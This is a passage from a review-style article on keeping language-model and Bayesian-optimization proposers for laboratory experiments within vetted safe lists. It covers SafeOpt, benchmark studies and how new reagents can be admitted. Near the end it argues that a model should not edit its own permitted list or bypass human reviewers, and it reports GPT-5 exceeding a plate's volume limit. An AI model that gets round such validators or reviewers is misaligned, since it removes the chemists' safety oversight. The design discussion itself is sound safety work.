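Before each run, software selects the list for the current state and gives it to the optimizer or compiles it into the grammar. The laboratory now has to check that each list is safe in its state and that a cleaning procedure chemists have vetted returns the reactor to the first state. Rinse water, for example, could react violently with leftover sodium hydride. The record of the state also has to be correct. If the robot logs a failed cleaning as complete, all 38 experiments become available again.

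Research on safe optimization often leaves this problem out. Sui and colleagues assume that a decision does not change the state of the system, which simplifies the algorithm and allows stronger proofs. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that recalculate the safe set for the current conditions, such as the load on a machine. That resembles switching between lists, but in a laboratory the proposer's own choices help determine which list comes next.

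### SafeOpt and safe sets that grow

All the methods so far need people to specify the permitted experiments in advance. Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm starts with a few experiments known to be safe and adds others as results come in. It requires a measurable quantity f that must stay above a threshold h. In the original version, f is also the quantity to be maximized, but later versions can measure safety separately.

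The algorithm assumes that f cannot change faster than a known rate L, called the Lipschitz constant. After each measurement, a Gaussian process gives a lower confidence bound ℓ(x) for every tested experiment x. SafeOpt then adds an untested experiment x′ to the safe set if

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

for some x already in the set, where d is the distance between the two experiments.

In an invented example, f is how far, in °C, a mixture's peak temperature is below the highest acceptable temperature, so h = 0. At a reagent concentration of 5 percent, the lower bound on this margin is 12 °C. If L is 4 °C per percentage point, the margin cannot fall below zero within 3 points, so SafeOpt permits concentrations up to 8 percent. If a test at 8 percent gives a lower bound of 6 °C, SafeOpt can extend the limit by 1.5 points, to 9.5 percent.

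Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt runs only safe experiments and finds one close to the best it can safely reach. The proof assumes a correct L, a safe starting set, a limit on measurement noise and a bound on the function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee can fail in up to one campaign in 20. The set of permitted experiments also depends on the measurements, so nobody can check it before the campaign, as they can with a fixed list.

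These assumptions are hard to meet in chemistry. If f were based on the maximum self-heating rates of Yang's two mixtures of sodium hydride and DMF, L would have to be at least about 42 °C per minute for each percentage point of sodium hydride. A user who had seen only dilute mixtures could easily choose a smaller value. It is also unclear what distance to assign between two solvents such as toluene and DMSO.

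Practical versions of SafeOpt have often departed from its proof. The original formula for the width of the confidence bounds contains the term 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of experiments and γ measures how much they can reveal about the function. After 100 experiments with δ = 0.05, even γ = 1 gives bounds of about 363 standard deviations on each side, which is too wide to permit much exploration. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that all known implementations instead used rules of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations.

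They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, and 2,862 of the runs included at least one unsafe choice. This 29 percent failure rate comes from a single function and should not be taken as typical, but it shows that the shortcut can lead the algorithm to make the unsafe choices it was designed to avoid. Newer formulas give much narrower bounds that are still valid. The norm bound is still hard to obtain, so Fiedler and colleagues also designed a version whose safety depends only on L and a limit on the noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe under its own assumptions. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications still set the width by rule of thumb.

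SafeOpt uses separate rules to enlarge the set of experiments it considers safe and to choose from that set. Sui and colleagues also tested Safe-UCB, which used the same safety rule but always chose the experiment with the highest upper confidence bound. It also made very few unsafe choices, but it sometimes got stuck because it skipped borderline experiments that would have enlarged the set. A grammar-constrained language model could choose from SafeOpt's current set if the grammar were updated after each result. It should get the same protection under the same assumptions, but it would have no guarantee of finding a near-optimal experiment.

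### What each design has to trust

Every design depends on the people who decide what is safe and on the software that turns a record into robot commands. The other components differ:

| Design | Other components that have to work correctly |
|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization on a vetted list | The code that returns an entry from the list |
| Bayesian optimization with a constraint function | The constraint function and the search that applies it |
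| Masked language model | The conversion of the list into a grammar, the grammar engine, the handling of refusals and incomplete replies, and the program that extracts the final record |
| Unmasked language model with a validator | The validator and the barrier that stops commands from reaching the robot any other way |
| SafeOpt | The starting set, the values of L and the other bounds, the safety measurements and the code |
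| Any design with a list that depends on history | The record of stock, waste and residues, and the software that selects the list |

The language model itself does not appear in the table, because membership in the list does not depend on it.

The masked model depends on more software than the optimizer does, but a laboratory can remove most of the added risk by having the model write experiment codes, which are then looked up in a table of recipes. If the grammar engine fails and the model writes something other than a listed code, the lookup finds no recipe and the robot does nothing. If all the codes are the same length, an incomplete reply such as "exp-1" also matches nothing in the table.

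## How well language models search inside a fixed list

A language model restricted to a list may still choose poorly from it. Researchers usually test how well a model chooses by using reactions for which chemists have already measured every combination on the list. Software looks up the recorded result of each proposal, so one group can simulate hundreds of campaigns and compare each outcome with the best entry on the list.

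In a 2025 comparison, language models beat standard Bayesian optimizers on several reactions, but in two 2026 studies they mostly did worse than good optimizers. Much of the difference comes from the choice of optimizers and the kind of list searched.

### Six measured reactions

MacKnight and colleagues compared 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with six versions of Bayesian optimization. Each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each of six datasets:

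| Reaction | Combinations | Best language models compared with Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura coupling (conversion) | 960 | Little difference, since even random search typically reached about 100% |
| Suzuki–Miyaura coupling (yield) | 3,696 | Level or better |
| Amide coupling | 648 | Level or better |
| Reductive amination | 768 | Better |
| Buchwald–Hartwig coupling | 4,608 | Better |
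| Chan–Lam coupling | 1,920 | Usually worse |

The language models had the largest advantage where good conditions were rare. In the Buchwald–Hartwig data, 20 experiments cover 0.4 percent of the list, and there are 24 additives to choose from. An optimizer that treats the additives as unrelated labels learns nothing specific about an additive until it tests that one, but a language model can use information from its training texts about similar compounds.

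Three of the six optimizers received calculated molecular properties as chemical information. This improved their results on amide coupling but worsened them on the Buchwald–Hartwig and Suzuki yield data. A chemist setting up such an optimizer therefore has to choose which properties to include, and a poor choice can be worse than including none.

The Chan–Lam reaction makes both a wanted and an unwanted product. The dataset has about three measurements for each combination, and these sometimes disagree. The ranking of language models and optimizers depended on how MacKnight and colleagues scored these repeats. When they used the lowest measurement, the optimizers usually did better. When they used the average, some language models matched the optimizers, and when they used the highest, several did better than the optimizers. The models may have given too much weight to a single good measurement.

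Some models improved when the prompt included the whole paper that reported the Chan–Lam data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then beat the optimizers even on the lowest measurement. But that paper is about finding the best conditions for this reaction, so the prompt may have contained part of the answer.

The language models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward were the most consistent from one campaign to the next. Anthropic supported the group's research with free model credits.

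### Stronger optimizers and longer campaigns

A language model may look good because the optimizer it is compared with is a poor fit for the problem. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore took most of their optimizers from papers that had developed them for the same datasets. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven lists of 301 to 159,129 candidates. Two lists contained reaction conditions, and the others contained protein variants, short peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. Each campaign consisted of 30 to 100 experiments in ten batches.

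Their main score was

score = (A − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

where A is the best result found so far, averaged over the whole campaign. Random search scores 0 and the best optimizer scores 1. If random search averages 60 percent yield, the best optimizer 80 percent and a language model 75 percent, the model scores 0.75. Akke and colleagues calculated a similar score for how many of the top 2 percent of candidates each method found.

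In one set of runs with reasoning switched on, the 95 percent interval for the language models' average score was 0.66 to 0.82. The models did far better than random search, but no setup matched the best optimizer on average. That standard is demanding because a laboratory does not know in advance which acquisition function will work best on its reaction. Akke and colleagues also compared the models with the average of four acquisition functions, and no setup clearly beat that average.

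The language models beat the best optimizer on two lists, the solar-cell molecules and the peptides. The published optimizer had performed poorly on both, and Akke and colleagues had replaced it with one developed for chemical reactions. The language models' clearest wins therefore came where nobody had tailored the optimizer to the problem.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ActMOF*, studied a different kind of list, made up of recipes for metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Each recipe set five numbers: the volumes of an aluminum solution, a base and added water, and the heating time and temperature. The allowed values give 6,101,172 recipes. A statistical model built from 95 real syntheses supplied the result for each recipe, and it predicts no crystals for 94 percent of them.

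Each campaign began with three random recipes and continued in batches of three up to 120 experiments. When GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 chose the recipes themselves, they performed worse than the leading Gaussian-process optimizers. A hybrid that alternated between a language model and a Gaussian process performed about as well as the leading optimizers, but no better.

Sheng and colleagues tested the language models under less than ideal conditions. They ran the two GPT-5 models at the lowest reasoning setting available, instructed the models to choose from a "candidate_pool" that was missing from the prompt, and required one exploratory recipe in every batch. Chance also affected the results, because each method ran only five times, from different random recipes, and only 35 of the 195 starting batches contained a recipe that produced crystals. Two of the optimizers seemed to differ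 in the early rounds, but the difference disappeared when they started from the same recipes.

Still, the result fits the advice of MacKnight and colleagues, who recommend language models for choosing among named chemicals in well-studied reactions when the budget is small, and Bayesian optimization for continuous quantities. Every field in *ActMOF* was a number, and 120 experiments gave the optimizers plenty of data.

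An optimizer can also get prior knowledge from earlier experiments. In the laboratory, Sheng and colleagues used a Gaussian process trained on the 95 syntheses to choose conditions for six related materials. They ran 12 experiments for each material, and 67 of the 72 produced crystals. A laboratory with good data on a similar reaction may therefore need a language model's chemical knowledge less.

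### How widely the models search

To measure the variety in a campaign, MacKnight and colleagues used Shannon entropy. For a field with n options, of which option j makes up a share pⱼ of the experiments, the normalized entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂ n

A field's normalized entropy is 0 if the campaign uses one option throughout and 1 if it uses all options equally often. For example, if a campaign of 20 experiments can choose among four solvents, using each five times gives 1, while using one 17 times and the others once each gives 0.42. The campaign's entropy is the average over all fields.

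By this measure, the language models generally explored more than the Bayesian optimizers. Akke and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with a measure they call novelty, the fraction of fields in which a proposal differs from the most similar earlier experiment. If a five-field proposal changes only the solvent of an earlier experiment, its novelty is 0.2. Models that reasoned before choosing stayed closer to their earlier experiments than every statistical method did, except one designed to change a single field of the best experiment so far.

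Both findings can be true. With four bases and four solvents, for example, a campaign can test all 16 pairs by changing one field at a time. It uses every option equally often, so its entropy is 1, but each new experiment is as close as possible to an earlier one. The two studies also used different models, lists and optimizers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The models' stated plans do not explain the low novelty of their choices. The models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of the reasoning texts that Akke and colleagues analyzed, but those that chose without a statistical tool did not pick more novel experiments when their reasoning emphasized exploration more. An extra instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty had no clear effect on novelty either.

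Removing the table of past results from the prompt made the model's choices more exploratory. In this test, the model never saw the results themselves but could still use a statistical tool that learned from them. The change suggests that a long list of past experiments in the prompt draws the model toward similar ones. Removing the table had no clear effect on the score, perhaps because local search works better on some lists than on others.

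The models also reacted too strongly to new results. For someone who updates beliefs rationally, the expected value of the next belief equals the current one:

E[bₜ₊₁ | results so far] = bₜ

For example, bₜ could be the probability, after round t, that DMF is the best solvent. Anyone who can predict that this probability will fall after the next experiment should already have lowered it. Akke and colleagues had another language model estimate such probabilities from 13,484 reasoning texts. High estimates tended to fall back and low ones to rise, as expected if each result changes them too much.

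Random errors in the probability estimates would also look like overreaction, so Akke and colleagues developed a correction and tested it on a simulated rational agent. With the correction, the agent no longer appeared to overreact, but the language models still did. The result still depends on probabilities that one model estimated from another model's text. In a laboratory, overreacting to one lucky yield or faulty measurement could send the next batch in the wrong direction.

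### Names, codes and wording

Renaming the options can change the model's choices even when the underlying experiments stay the same. Akke and colleagues showed this by running each campaign with three kinds of prompt. The first gave the real chemical names and properties. The second kept most of the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third removed all the chemistry, and the model chose among words for things like cars, birds and trees.

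The clearest example is a palladium-catalyzed reaction with 12 possible ligands, which are molecules that bind to the metal and change how it behaves. The best one is CgMe-PPh, and the best-known is X-Phos. A search on Google Scholar for X-Phos with palladium gave 2,600 results, compared with 13 for CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 divided its choices as follows:

| Prompt | CgMe-PPh (best) | X-Phos (best known) |
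|---|---|---|
| Real names and properties | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Unrelated words | 48.5% | 12.3% |

Choosing at random would select each ligand 8.3 percent of the time. With the real names, GPT-5.4 picked the best ligand less often than that, and in a fifth of its campaigns it never mentioned the ligand. When it did mention the ligand, it sometimes described it as "unknown, high risk". Qwen3.5 had the same bias to a lesser degree, but the other three models showed no significant effect.

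Naming the target can also affect which variants the models propose. When the prompt named the enzyme TrpB, which makes the amino acid tryptophan, the share of tryptophan in the models' first batch of protein variants rose from 4.8 to 6.5 percent. Tryptophan makes up only 0.2 percent of the amino acids in the best variants. The effect was no longer significant over the whole campaign, so the models corrected at least part of it as results came in.

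Despite these examples, showing the models the real names may help on average. Across all seven lists, the chemical information saved about one batch of experiments, though the 95 percent interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. In the runs with average scores of 0.66 to 0.82, removing the chemical information gave scores of 0.63 to 0.77, so much of the models' success came from general pattern-finding that works on any list. A laboratory could request half of each batch using real names and half using neutral labels, which would give an obscure but promising reagent a better chance of being chosen.

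The order of the options may also affect the choice. Akke and colleagues shuffled the options between campaigns, which keeps one order from favoring a particular option throughout but does not measure the effect. A laboratory can measure the effect on its own list by sending the same prompt with the options in several orders. Wording is worth testing in the same way, because MacKnight and colleagues warn that their results probably depend on how the prompt describes the task and represents the chemicals.

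### Memorized results

All of these reactions come from published research. If a model's training texts included the table of results, the model could recall the best conditions without searching, and its score would not predict how well it would do on a new reaction.

Akke and colleagues found one such case. They had planned to include a list of 192 perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. Given the real names, every model consistently included one of the three best candidates in its first batch of three, before seeing any results. A random batch would include one about 5 percent of the time. When labels replaced the names, the models lost this ability, and the team removed the list from their main results.

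On the other seven lists, the models often scored about as well with labels and properties as with real names. This is good evidence against simple recall, though weaker for the proteins and peptides, where the amino acids kept their names.

MacKnight and colleagues answer the objection with their results on amide coupling. The language models did well on this reaction, even though the data had appeared recently and were unlikely to be in their training texts. This is reasonable evidence that the models can succeed without having been trained on the table. However, amide coupling is very common in drug research, so the models could still have learned which conditions usually work.

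This knowledge helps in a real laboratory, provided the new reaction resembles well-known ones. The weak results on Chan–Lam coupling suggest the advantage may shrink for less familiar chemistry, but MacKnight and colleagues attribute those results partly to the two products and the conflicting measurements.

Two of the six datasets in the 2025 comparison are Suzuki reactions, and their results deserve the most caution. Akke and colleagues avoided Suzuki reactions because the models seemed to know them well. A campaign on a reaction with no published results would show how well the models search when they can't recall results from training, and MacKnight and colleagues call for tests of this kind.

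### A model that writes the scoring rule

A language model can contribute chemical knowledge without naming an experiment. In *CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than the azo-dye campaign, GPT-5.4 writes a program that scores the untested experiments. Each round has these steps:

1. Several conventional methods rank the untested experiments, and software combines the rankings to choose a default.
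2. GPT-5.4 reviews the results and decides whether to keep, revise or replace its scoring program.
3. Software tests any new program. It must run without errors, give every experiment a finite score and give the same scores when the order of the list changes.
4. The program's favorite becomes the alternative, unless fixed rules replace it with one that has more support from the conventional rankings or explores a new part of the list.
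5. A comparison rule chooses between the default and the alternative. If no valid program is available, the default runs.

The test in step 3 removes one kind of prompt sensitivity, because the order of the list can no longer affect the scores. The order could still affect which program GPT-5.4 writes.

Liu, Kong and colleagues tested the system on eight lists of 792 to 11,088 reaction conditions. Each campaign had five starting experiments and ten chosen ones, and each method ran 30 times from the same starting points. The table gives the average gap between the best result found and the best on the list, as a percentage of the full range of results, for four of the eight:

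| Method | Suzuki | Acid–amine coupling | Buchwald–Hartwig A | Direct arylation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE* | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Conventional rankings alone | 10.3 | 16.1 | 8.7 | 20.6 |
| Scoring program alone | 22.9 | 18.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| Best other optimizer on that list | 2.8 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 14.5 |

*CARE* had the smallest gap on all eight lists. Without the conventional rankings, the scoring program did poorly, and on two of four lists it did worse than the rankings alone. The full system used GPT-5.4's alternative in only 52 of 300 decisions on the Suzuki list, 21 of which produced a new best result, and in 36 of 300 on the acid–amine list, 9 of which did.

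Combining more methods does not by itself explain the gain, since a mixture of six conventional methods without a language model had gaps of 18.1, 6.4 and 15.3 on the last three lists in the table. The gain also depended little on using GPT-5.4, since Gemini 2.5 Flash produced nearly the same results on the two lists where Liu, Kong and colleagues tried it.

The comparison with other optimizers is less certain. The other optimizers were adapted from published methods, and each used one fixed configuration for all 30 campaigns, while some of *CARE*'s rules were specific to the benchmark. A chemist might narrow *CARE*'s lead by tuning another optimizer to the reaction. On the acid–amine list, *CARE* found a condition in the top 1 percent in 8 of 30 campaigns, and two of the other optimizers each did so in 7.

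### Unlisted and repeated proposals

The four studies used different methods to keep proposals on the list:

| Study | What kept proposals on the list | What happened to an invalid proposal |
|---|---|---|
| MacKnight and colleagues | Options in the prompt and function calling | It used up one experiment and returned no result |
| Akke and colleagues | Instructions in the prompt and a program that read the reply | The program discarded it |
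| Sheng and colleagues | Structured output for the format, and a validator for ranges and repeats | The model had to redo the whole batch |
| Liu, Kong and colleagues | The language model only wrote a program for scoring listed experiments | None could occur |

None of these studies used masking to restrict a model's output to a list of complete experiments, so they do not measure how much the distortion from masking would affect a search.

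In the 2025 comparison, the prompt told the language models not to repeat experiments, but MacKnight and colleagues did not enforce this. Several models followed the instruction well. Others often repeated experiments, settled early on mediocre conditions and finished with poor results. In a campaign of 20 experiments, each repeat wastes 5 percent of the budget. The Bayesian optimizers and random search never repeated an experiment.

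*ActMOF* checked every proposal against the complete record of the campaign to catch repeats, because the prompt included only the last 45 experiments. If any recipe in a batch was out of range or a repeat, the software sent the model an error message and asked for a new batch. After three failed attempts, it ran three random recipes instead.

These rules affect what the scores mean. In *ActMOF*, a model's score includes any random recipes that the software ran in its place. In the 2025 comparison, a model with good chemical judgment could lose points for misspelling a solvent or forgetting that an experiment had already been run. A grammar that permits only the untested entries would prevent both errors, so the score would depend only on which experiments the model chose.

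## What a fixed list costs in discovery, and how it can grow

Benchmarks like those in the previous section compare each campaign with the best entry on a list. They cannot show whether a better experiment exists elsewhere, for example with a solvent that the chemists left out. For a laboratory that wants the best possible result, the shortfall has two parts:

best anywhere − best found = (best anywhere − best on the list) + (best on the list − best found)

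Suppose the best safe experiment would yield 95 percent, the best entry on the list yields 88 percent, and the campaign's best result is 85 percent. Of the 10 points lost, 7 are lost because the list omits the best safe experiment, and 3 because the search didn't find the best entry on the list. Even a perfect proposer limited to the list could recover only those 3 points. The calculation leaves out dangerous experiments because the laboratory could never safely obtain their yields.

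Adding entries can't increase the loss from the list, since the old best entry is still there, but it can increase the loss from the search. If the chemists add thousands of entries, one of which gives 95 percent, and the budget stays at 20 experiments, the campaign might reach only 80 percent, which is less than it would have reached with the shorter list.

### Why the loss from the list is usually unknown

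A laboratory can measure the loss from the search by running every entry. This is practical for 38 experiments, and chemists have done it for the reactions in the benchmarks. The loss from the list depends on experiments that nobody has written down, some of them with compounds that nobody has made. Trying a few of them gives only a lower bound on this loss. If the best of the 38 entries gives 88 percent and a chemist gets 92 percent with an unlisted base, the loss from the list is at least 4 percentage points.

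If results stop improving, either the list or the search could be responsible. Möller and colleagues asked their agent for a mixture of ethanol and sodium dodecyl sulfate whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The closest result was 67.8°, at the highest ethanol concentration the setup could prepare. The agent concluded that these two reagents probably could not reach the target, and recommended repeat measurements and a different formulation. This inference is reasonable because a best result at the edge of the permitted range suggests that the range is too narrow.

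Earlier in the same campaign, however, a data error had skewed the search. The software recorded an impossible mixture as an angle of 180°, the worst possible score, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20 percent ethanol. Anyone who had stopped there might have wrongly blamed the reagents. The campaign ended before anyone tried another formulation, so the agent's conclusion is still untested.

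### New reactions from known materials

A fixed list of starting materials can still lead to unexpected products. McNally, Prier and MacMillan (2011), in *Discovery of an α-Amino C–H Arylation Reaction Using the Strategy of Accelerated Serendipity*, looked for new reactions by pairing compounds that chemists would not expect to react with each other. A pool of 19 compounds, for example, gives 171 pairs. A robot put each pair in its own well with a catalyst system, and an instrument checked the mixtures for heavier molecules that might combine both starting materials. The team then repeated the screen with other catalysts.

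They designed the process so that one person could run and analyze about 1,000 reactions a day. Princeton University's *Princeton technique puts chemistry breakthroughs on the fast track* (2011) explains this number. MacMillan's doctoral work had depended on two unforeseen reactions in six years, about one every three years. One reaction a day for three years is nearly 1,100 reactions, so running that many in a day should make a discovery likely. If each reaction has a 1 in 1,100 chance of being a discovery, the chance of at least one in 1,100 reactions is about 63 percent.

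In the first 3,500 experiments, which used metal catalysts, the team found new catalysts for three known reactions. The team then switched to photoredox catalysts, which use light to transfer electrons between molecules, and found a new reaction within 1,000 experiments. The reaction joined an amine to a ring-shaped molecule with a yield of 11 percent. Changing the solvent, base and catalyst raised the yield to 85 percent. The products belong to a class found in 8 of the 100 top-selling drugs at the time.

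Granda, Donina and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning*, used an algorithm to decide what to mix. Their robot held 18 starting materials, which can form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, or 969 mixtures in total. A forerunner described by Dragone, Sans and colleagues (2017), in *An autonomous organic reaction search engine for chemical reactivity*, had covered 64 combinations. The newer robot worked as follows:

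1. It ran 90 random mixtures.
2. Software compared each mixture's spectra with the combined spectra of its ingredients and classified the mixture as reactive or unreactive.
3. A statistical model used these results to estimate how likely each untested mixture was to react.
4. The robot ran the most promising mixtures, and the model updated its estimates.

After the robot had tested just over 10 percent of the mixtures, the model predicted reactivity with more than 80 percent accuracy, although it had no information about the molecules' structures. A chemist followed up the results by hand and identified four new reactions, with yields of 18 to 28 percent. When Granda and colleagues compared them with 3.5 million known reactions, all four were among the 10 percent in which the product differed most from the starting materials.

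Finding something new also depends on what the laboratory measures. Chemistry World's *Automated exploration of chemical space finds two new reactions* describes a screen with tens of thousands of potential products, where automated data processing revealed two undiscovered reactions. In the article, John Hartwig of the University of California, Berkeley, says that what seems to be a minor product can lead to a reaction with an 80 percent yield. A laboratory that records only the yield of the intended product would miss such a reaction even if it were on the list.

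All these discoveries came from new combinations of known inputs. A grammar can permit such combinations, but chemists have to approve them without knowing what they will do. McNally and colleagues chose compounds that seemed harmless in pairs, and the search succeeded because one pair reacted when the team added a catalyst and light. That reaction was mild, but an unknown reaction could release heat or gas. Chemists can approve exploratory mixtures only with a wide safety margin, such as using amounts so small that the equipment would contain even a violent reaction.

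A new input is a material that is not on the list, such as TEMPO in the earlier Chan–Lam example. Someone has to propose it from outside the list.

### Three systems that could name new materials

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis*, tested a model called Chemma with and without a fixed list. Chemma is a version of the open model Llama 2, further trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. In the test with a list, it suggested ligands for two reactions from published datasets. If a suggested ligand was not in the dataset, the researchers asked again until Chemma suggested one that was. Chemma reached a yield of 100 percent on the fourth run for one reaction and 84 percent on the twelfth for the other.

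Zhang and colleagues also made three of the unlisted ligands that Chemma designed. Two gave yields of 6 and 16 percent, and the third barely reacted. The researchers concluded that the model has difficulty designing highly reactive ligands for reactions that were not in its training data.

For the test without a list, the researchers chose a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling that no one had reported. The first round compared nine ligands, two suggested by Chemma and seven by chemists, and every yield was below 15 percent. The researchers retrained Chemma on these results and asked for three more ligands. They also changed the solvent from p-xylene to 1,4-dioxane at the chemists' suggestion. One of the new ligands, tri(1-adamantyl)phosphine (PAd₃), gave 67 percent. Three further solvents did worse, bringing the search to 15 runs.

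The result shows that a good ligand lay outside the first nine, but not how much of the improvement came from the ligand. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing the first nine in dioxane, where one of them might have done equally well. Kumar and colleagues argue that such results should be credited to the whole system unless separate tests isolate one component. PAd₃ was also a known compound, so a longer list could have included it.

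OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks began their protein campaign with a fixed list, then expanded it with additions that GPT-5 proposed. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues wanted to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein with cell extracts instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 20-microliter reactions, and a validator checked the layout, the controls, the volumes and whether the laboratory stocked every reagent. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed.

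GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries in free text, and many of these suggested reagents that were not in stock. The team asked GPT-5 to rank the suggestions because there were so many. Staff then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly at first and more often in the next round. Several of them, including glucose, potassium phosphate and the building blocks of RNA, appear in the best mixtures. The final cost was $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best earlier method, and the amount of protein per liter rose by 27 percent.

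The new reagents may have contributed to this result, but the team also made other changes. Before the round with the largest jump, it gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Some of the new reagents could have come from the paper, although GPT-5 had already named several of them before receiving it. In the last round, reactions with adenosine, another suggested reagent, had about twice the median output of those without it. This comparison was not controlled, because GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained adenosine and could have changed other ingredients along with it.

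The paper's main text gives commercial availability as the test for admitting a reagent and does not mention a hazard review. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the validator as a check that the robots could physically run the experiments. The added reagents named in the paper are mostly ordinary biochemicals, and the reactions were tiny, so the campaign is weak evidence about admitting hazardous reagents.

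*PerovAgent* (Cha, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the most freedom, but tested its proposals only in computer calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol designed ligands to coat perovskite nanocrystals, which are used in solar cells and light-emitting diodes. It could propose any molecule with 3 to 50 non-hydrogen atoms, made from a short list of elements. Software rejected duplicates, invalid structures and ligands of the wrong type, then calculated how strongly each remaining ligand would bind to the crystal.

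Ten campaigns proposed 1,426 different ligands, but nobody made the molecules. On average, the binding energy of the best ligand improved from −3.59 to −4.64 electronvolts (more negative means stronger binding). The best ligand from each campaign attached to the crystal through phosphonate or phosphate groups, which earlier research had already found to bind strongly. A fixed library built around these groups might have contained ligands that were just as good, but Cha and colleagues did not report a comparison with one.

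| Study | What the model could name | What happened before a test | Evidence that new entries helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Any ligand, in the open test | Chemists ran the experiments themselves | PAd₃ gave 67%, but the solvent changed too |
| Smith and colleagues | Stocked reagents in designs, anything in notes | Software checked stock and volumes, and staff bought new reagents | Several were in the best mixtures, but much else changed |
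| Cha and colleagues | Any molecule within limits on elements, size and type | Software checked those limits | Calculated binding improved, with no fixed library for comparison |

The strongest new finding in *PerovAgent* was a design rule. In four campaigns, the model independently proposed that ligands bind better if a carbon–carbon triple bond sits next to the phosphorus atom. In five pairs of molecules designed to test this, the triple bond improved binding by an average of 0.56 electronvolts over a double bond, and more accurate calculations supported this. A rule like this can help chemists extend a list because it suggests a group of entries to consider.

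### How a new entry can join the list

A laboratory can keep the mask on every experiment and still let the model suggest additions. The record needs one field for the experiment and another for a request:

```json
{
  "experiment": "exp-17",
  "request": "Add cesium carbonate as a base in toluene. It may dissolve better than potassium carbonate."
}
```

The grammar limits the first field to listed codes and permits any text in the second. The program that controls the robot reads only the first. Unlike the "none of these" entry, which runs nothing, a request lets the campaign continue while chemists consider the suggestion. A laboratory could process requests as follows:

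1. Software collects the requests, groups those for the same material and shows the chemists how often each one came up.
2. A chemist turns the request into complete experiments, with amounts, conditions and apparatus, and looks for known hazards.
3. If the hazard data are incomplete, the laboratory measures the heat released by the most demanding mixture.
4. A trained person runs a small trial with suitable protection.
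5. Reviewers sign a new version of the list, and software rebuilds the grammar and repeats the containment check.

The reasons a model gives for a request can save the chemists time, but the chemists should treat even persuasive ones as hypotheses to check. In *PerovAgent*, the model predicted whether each change to a molecule would strengthen or weaken its binding. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both outcomes, was 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for always predicting weaker binding. In one case it expected an added amino group to strengthen binding, but the calculation showed weaker binding.

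A small trial can reveal an obvious problem, such as rapid gas release, but it provides little information about rare accidents. Even after ten trials without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A trial therefore can't replace heat measurements.

Chemists can save time by vetting more experiments than the proposer needs at first. Möller and colleagues used a growing list in a computer search for laser materials. Their fragments could form 462,672 molecules, but the search began with 360. After 16 results, software took the fragments in the best candidates, added similar ones and enlarged the list to 2,592. In a chemistry laboratory, software could enlarge the active list this way without new approval if every added experiment was already in a larger vetted set.

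Numerical ranges can sometimes grow automatically, as in SafeOpt, but that method is hard to apply to a new reagent.

### What the guarantee means when the list changes

Let Dₜ be the list used for run t, and S the safe set. The mask ensures that the experiment in run t belongs to Dₜ, so every run is safe if

Dₜ ⊆ S for every t

The laboratory can check a fixed list once, before the campaign. If the list can grow, the laboratory has to check each new version before using it. Over the whole campaign, the model could reach any experiment that the reviewers would approve on request. The model still cannot bypass the reviewers, but the guarantee now depends on their judgment throughout the campaign.

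For this reason, the model should not have permission to edit the list, and neither should any agent working for it or any software that approves requests without a vetted rule. A chemist who knows the hazards should approve each new entry, and a second person should check the final file. The platform that Möller and colleagues used for flow chemistry has a similar safeguard for physical changes, since a technician has to log in locally and certify the vial arrangement before any chemistry can begin.

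Changing the list can also cause more ordinary mistakes:

- **Reused codes.** If "exp-17" meant one recipe last week and another today, the model may misread its own history, and an old proposal could run the wrong recipe. A retired code should stay retired.
- **Mixed versions.** The prompt, the grammar, the validator and the recipe table should all use the same version, and every proposal should carry its version number.
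- **Queued experiments.** When chemists remove an entry because of a newly discovered hazard, they also have to cancel any runs of it that are already waiting.
- **Leftovers from other runs.** If the laboratory keeps a separate list for each state of the equipment, chemists have to decide which lists the new entry belongs on.

The rules may also need tightening during a campaign. In one of its plates at Ginkgo, GPT-5 tried to reduce the required buffer to make room for other reagents, and the actual volume exceeded the 20-microliter limit. Smith and colleagues then added a check to the validator. In another plate, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well. These were the only two seriously flawed plates they found among 480. Neither was dangerous, but the same kinds of error could be serious with a reactive chemical.

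### How review time limits discovery

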